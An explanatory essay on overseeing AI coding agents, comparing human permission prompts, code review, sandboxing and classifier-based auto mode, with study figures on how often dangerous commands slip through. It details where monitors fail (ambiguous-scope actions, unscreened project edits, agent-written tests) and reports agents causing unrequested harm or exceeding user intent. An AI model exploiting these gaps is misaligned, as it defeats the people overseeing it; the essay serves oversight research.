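Anthropic paid a research vendor to test this with a planted error, as the medical experiments did. The vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated screening system. The published totals imply these results:

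| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

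This is strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, and fairly good evidence that they get worse during a long session. It probably overstates how careless they are at work, because the testers were in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose and may have assumed that the vendor had made it safe. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

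People did better in an experiment where unsafe requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's actions, such as sending files, in office tasks rather than coding. Half of the 12 requests each person saw were unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send a file built from the full invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file with earlier steps.

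Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

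Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. At 100 prompts a day, the best display would take 28 minutes longer than the plain one, and participants rated it considerably more demanding. Programmers might not keep up that effort on real prompts, where unsafe requests are far rarer.

A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people test a new way of presenting a web-browsing agent's work. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

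### Review of the finished code

A programmer who approves every step without looking may still catch a mistake before the code is used. Teams usually check for mistakes through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone can inspect before merging it into the project.

Software now does much of that inspection. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests written by agents and by people in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for people's. Of those reviewed, 58% were reviewed only by other AI agents and 8% only by people. Humans therefore left a recorded review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. Some people may have read the code without commenting, and about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than reviews.

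Teams seem to choose which changes to check. Among projects that merge some code unreviewed, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For human authors, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The share of agents' work that went unreviewed was falling, though. When people review AI-written code, they may also spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

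Skipping the tests when reviewing an agent's code may be riskier than it looks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who struggle to review an agent's code sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. If the agent also wrote the tests and nobody read them, a pass shows only that the code behaves as the agent's own tests specify.

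Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what happens when code passes its checks but is wrong. Each of 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. In one, a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

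They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did some checking beyond what the study required, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. The checks were often the wrong ones. Rerunning the supplied billing example would never expose the missing refund, while testing a charge and an equal refund would. In five cases, the programmer produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it. After 79% of the misses, programmers rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

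Visible failures may have briefly made programmers more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is suggestive at best. The fix rate also rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown everyone their first results. Feedback is a likely reason, though practice could have had the same effect.

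### Confining the agent

If the agent can't reach anything valuable, most of its actions don't need approval. A sandbox uses the computer's operating system to limit what the agent can reach. In Claude Code's version, the agent can read files and change those in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. The programmer gets a prompt only when the agent needs access beyond these limits.

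Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox's limits also hold when the programmer is tired, and they don't depend on anyone judging the agent's intentions correctly. But a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, and each new task may need access to something outside. The boundary can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's most consequential containment failure involved a network filter it had built itself, while the standard components held up.

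### Automated screening

Auto mode replaces the human approver with a second AI model, called a classifier. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without screening. The classifier checks everything else, including commands and network requests. It receives the programmer's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway it. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the programmer gets ordinary permission prompts again.

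On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. How many dangerous actions it misses depends heavily on the test:

| Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases from Anthropic staff | 17% |
| The 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to auto mode | 7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

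The first figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The last figure comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave the agent tasks with a clear aim but an unclear scope, and judged 253 of the resulting actions. More than a third were project edits, which auto mode is designed not to screen. Even among the actions it did screen, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't see this as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so today's rate may be lower.

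Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the planted-command result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions.

Screening could improve much more if it examined the effects of commands instead of their text. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system that runs each command in a sandbox, gives an AI approver a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the approver refuses. On tasks with harm hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases under this system, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The new system blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks. But it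 can't undo anything that has left the computer, so it has to keep the network closed or tightly restricted.

### Asking about risky steps or whole plans

Products differ in when they still prompt the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that appear when OpenAI's Codex needs to leave its sandbox, when the code editor Cursor rates an action as high-risk, or when an action matches a rule the user has set.

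Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would remove nearly all prompts. Anthropic used a model to classify about a million actions by its business customers' agents, and the model labeled 0.8% of them irreversible. A person or a program would still have to identify which actions are irreversible.

Cursor uses a classifier to review agents' actions. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats involve any interruption. These figures show that users get fewer prompts, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions go through.

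Approving a plan lets the programmer think about the whole task once, before the agent starts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. But a plan to "fix the delivery dates and clean up" doesn't specify which folder the agent will delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user wanted. Plan approval therefore works better alongside a sandbox or screening than in place of them.

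### The dispute over step-by-step approval

Hardly anyone in this debate defends a prompt before every action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behavior. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Anthropic itself regards auto mode as a best effort, not a security guarantee.

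The best argument for keeping human approval is that the user knows what they meant. A user who says "clean up the branches" knows whether that includes the team's shared ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

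People can also supervise agents fairly well when they pay attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised a web-browsing agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. However, they often avoided the manipulation by stopping the task, and they noticed less of the rest of the page while following the agent.

The argument for automation is that few programmers read every prompt carefully, so automated approval should realistically be compared with a tired person on the fiftieth prompt. Some would also automate the review of finished code. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites Monperrus, who argues that inspection by agents will replace human code review.

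Interrupting an agent is a weaker substitute for approving its actions than supporters suggest. It works when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but a deletion may be over before anyone can react. In February, Anthropic presented interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but it later acknowledged that users must be technical and attentive enough to notice a problem. It expects noticing problems to get harder as people run several agents at once.

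In practice, automation is replacing permission prompts. Claude Code made auto mode the default for new sessions on some plans in August 2026, and by November 12 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Cursor's screening is also on by default for new users.

Screening actions with a classifier may make the remaining human reviews more effective. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the rate in Anthropic's experiment, a programmer who faced a prompt for every action would catch one or two of the dangerous ones. A classifier that caught 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones would block about nine dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If the programmer then reviewed those 49, nearly one in five would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000, and reading them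 carefully would take minutes. The programmer would not see the dangerous action that the classifier missed.
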